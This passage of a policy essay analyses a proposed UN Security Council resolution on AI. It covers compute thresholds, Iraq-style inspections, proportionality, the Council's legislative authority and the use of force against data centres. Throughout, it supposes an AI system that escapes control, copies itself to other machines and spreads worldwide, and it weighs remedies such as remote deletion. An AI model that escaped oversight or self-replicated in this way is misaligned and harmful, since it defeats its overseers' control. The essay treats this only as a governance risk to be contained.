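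These numbers go out of date quickly because developers keep finding more efficient methods. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 study by Ho and others, used a different method and found somewhat faster progress. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below even the European threshold. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. On the company's published figures, training R1's base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

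The averages may exaggerate how much small developers gain. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help mainly at large scale, and that small models had improved much more slowly than people thought. A fixed threshold might therefore stay effective longer against a hobbyist than against a well-funded company. But it would still miss abilities that a model gains after its main training, for example when its operator gives it more computing time for each answer.

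The 150-kilometre missile limit in resolution 687 did not need updating, because a missile with that range will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. Nuclear equipment is more like AI, in that a fixed definition can go out of date. Resolution 1737 dealt with this by referring to technical lists and letting a committee of the Council add items. Resolution 1540 defined "related materials" as whatever the relevant treaties, arrangements or national lists cover, so the definition can change without another Council vote.

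A committee of the Security Council would be a poor choice for keeping an AI threshold up to date. According to the Council's meeting record, France's representative said when the Council adopted resolution 1540 that the resolution's committee would make all its decisions unanimously, so any member could block a change. In August 2025, according to the United Nations meeting summary, speakers were still discussing whether a form the committee had last revised in 2017 was adequate for new technology. The Iran committee had no chair in September 2026 and could do no work.

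A technical body outside the Council could update the compute threshold faster. It could also use compute only to decide which models to test, and base the stricter duties on the results, such as whether a model could copy itself to other machines. The tests measure the danger more directly than compute does, but they require a model that already exists, so they can't determine who needs a licence to start training. Lowering the threshold every year would catch more efficient models, but it would also bring more companies and universities under supervision each time.

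### Could anyone check?

Much of what inspectors had to watch in Iraq had both peaceful and military uses, and AI inspectors would face the same problem. A 1994 United Nations report describes how the inspectors in Iraq combined the country's declarations with their own inspections to list the sites, equipment and materials to monitor. They had found Iraq's earlier declarations inadequate and demanded new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* lists the Security Council's 1996 decision to add a mechanism for monitoring Iraq's relevant imports and exports. Inspectors of data centres would also need several sources of evidence, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather.

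David Kay, the first head of the American-led weapons search after the invasion, thought that continued monitoring would have detected a restart of Iraq's nuclear programme or the industrial production of missiles. But he told Arms Control Today that it would not have stopped "small-scale cheating" with chemical or biological weapons (*Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, 2004). The same probably applies to AI. A very large training run would be hard to conceal, but running a copy of a finished model on a few rented machines would be an easy way to cheat on a small scale.

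Proving that something is gone is harder still. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* notes that inspectors made considerable progress between 1991 and 1998 but could not verify Iraq's claim to have destroyed everything. Arms Control Today reports that Iraq had in fact destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and apparently its biological weapons by 1992. If inspectors couldn't confirm a largely true claim about tonnes of chemicals, governments could hardly be sure they had deleted the last copy of an escaped system. The draft's ninety-day limit would at least make the Council decide regularly whether the remaining doubt justified more disconnections.

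Honest disclosure can also harm the party that makes it. In 1995 Iraq gave the inspectors many documents showing that it had deceived them before, and the inspectors demanded more. The search team's report concluded that Iraq "learned to equate cooperation" with longer sanctions and more scrutiny. AI companies would draw the same lesson if they lost their licence for every incident they reported. The draft should therefore punish concealment more severely than the incident, unless the company had been reckless.

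Iraq also suspected inspectors of spying, and they had worked closely with American intelligence. With AI, the suspicion would be at least as strong, because stolen model weights would be very valuable and might have military uses. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's experts near its weights. National inspectors could do the work while international staff checked sealed records or chip counts, but this would depend heavily on trusting the host government.

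### How much is too much?

Article 41 does not require measures to be proportionate, meaning no more burdensome than the danger justifies. The ICTY judges gave the Council wide discretion over which measures are suitable, so a court would rarely intervene. Governments would still object to an order that did more damage than the system it was meant to stop, and so would judges reviewing the national laws that carried it out.

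The earlier resolutions contain some safeguards worth copying. Resolution 1737 allowed exceptions for food, medicine and other humanitarian purposes, and China's representative stressed that the sanctions were "limited and reversible". The Council affirmed in the preamble to resolution 1540 that its controls should not hamper peaceful cooperation. An AI resolution could exempt hospitals and emergency services until they had a replacement, and let a country with no large developers apply only the reporting duty and the joint action.

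Proportionality affects the three cases differently. Suspending one hosted system after a serious attack is a small burden with a clear reason. Disconnecting parts of the internet to stop an escaped system is a heavy burden, justified only if the harm is already grave. Licensing a class of systems before anything has happened is the hardest to judge, because it burdens many companies at once and its benefit depends on a forecast that scientists dispute. Requiring incident reporting and a working shutdown procedure is a small enough burden to be reasonable even if the forecast is wrong.

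### May fifteen governments write rules for everyone?

The most serious legal objection to the draft is that the Council was set up to deal with particular crises, and that general rules belong in treaties that states are free to reject. The lawyer Matthew Happold made this argument in 2003 about resolution 1373, in which the Council ordered all states to act against terrorist financing. In his view, the Council exceeded its powers because it imposed general duties without a time limit or a link to a specific threat.

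Resolution 1540 raised similar concerns. Reaching Critical Will, a group that campaigns for disarmament, reports in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* that the five permanent members discussed the American draft among themselves for months before anyone else could take part. The Acronym Institute reports that states and observers questioned whether the Council was taking on a legislative role, although the institute thinks the final text addressed many of their concerns.

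In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), Stefan Talmon accepted that the Council was legislating but defended its power to do so within limits. Article 39 applies to "any" threat and is not expressly limited to a single crisis, and Article 41 leaves the choice of measures open. In his view, the Council may adopt general rules on a particular danger when peace requires them, provided that they are proportionate and reflect what states in general want, but it may not legislate on every subject.

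Practice favours Talmon, since the Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously and most states have since reported on what they did to comply. But reporting takes little effort, and a government can do it without conceding that the Council may legislate. A temporary arrangement can also become a lasting one. The Council set up the 1540 committee for no more than two years, and the committee's mandate now runs until November 2032.

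The objection is stronger for AI than it was for weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1540 filled gaps in existing treaties and expressly left their rights and obligations unchanged. No comparable worldwide treaty covers AI safety, so the Council would write the basic rules itself, largely on the terms of the United States and China. By Talmon's standard, licensing and chip controls would probably fail for now, because states have not shown that they want them. Incident reporting has a better chance, and the Council could limit the requirement to two years to give states time to negotiate a treaty.

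The clause on joint action is much easier to defend, because it would apply only to a system that the Council had found to have escaped, and only for ninety days. Happold thinks the Council is meant for this kind of emergency.

### Force against a data centre

Article 42 would allow the Council to authorise an attack on a data centre if it considered peaceful measures inadequate, even if the host state had broken no law. If the host state asked for help shutting the data centre down, its consent would allow other states to assist without relying on Article 42.

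An authorisation would settle whether states may use force, but not what they may attack. In a war, a building is normally a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it gives a definite military advantage. A commercial data centre that an escaped AI system has broken into may not meet that test, even if the system is a threat to the peace. Hospitals or water companies might depend on the same machines, and attackers would also have to weigh the harm to civilians.

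Deleting copies of a system remotely probably counts as a peaceful measure if it causes no physical damage, since Article 41 includes cutting communications. Governments disagree about when a cyber operation becomes a use of force, so a resolution should specify what it permits.

A state that attacks without Council authorisation has to rely on self-defence. An agreed pause or an inspection duty does not create a right of self-defence, and a breach of either is not by itself an armed attack. In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breaches of resolution 687 had revived an earlier authorisation to use force, but most other governments rejected that argument. To prevent such arguments, the Council could cite only Article 41 and state that any use of force needs a new decision. Russia's representative similarly said in 2006 that the measures against Iran should not permit force.

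### What a recommendation could achieve

The Council could recommend all six clauses instead of making them binding. If it did so under Chapter VI, it would not need a determination under Article 39, so it would not have to decide whether a threat must be someone's conduct. A permanent member could still veto the recommendation, but might let it pass even if it would block a binding order.

Such a decision would work best where companies and governments already have reasons to cooperate. Leading developers asked for shared incident reporting at the September briefing, and few governments would want an escaped system running in their territory. Even a pause can work by agreement, as Iran's voluntary two-year suspension showed. Licensing is weaker because a country that stayed outside could attract developers that others had turned away. Chip controls have the same weakness, since a single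 willing exporter can supply the customers that all the others reject.

A recommendation has legal drawbacks too. Article 103 would not give it priority over an investment treaty, and it would not give the American president any power under section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act. A company that cut off a customer because of a Council recommendation would have a weaker defence in court than one that did so to comply with a national law.

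The Council can also start with advice and move on to orders, as it did with Iran. It issued a statement in March 2006, made its demand in July and imposed sanctions in December. Nine months may be acceptable for licensing rules, but an escaped system could spread across the world in that time. Governments should therefore agree on the technical details of joint action beforehand, even in a non-binding text, so that in an emergency they only have to decide whether to act.
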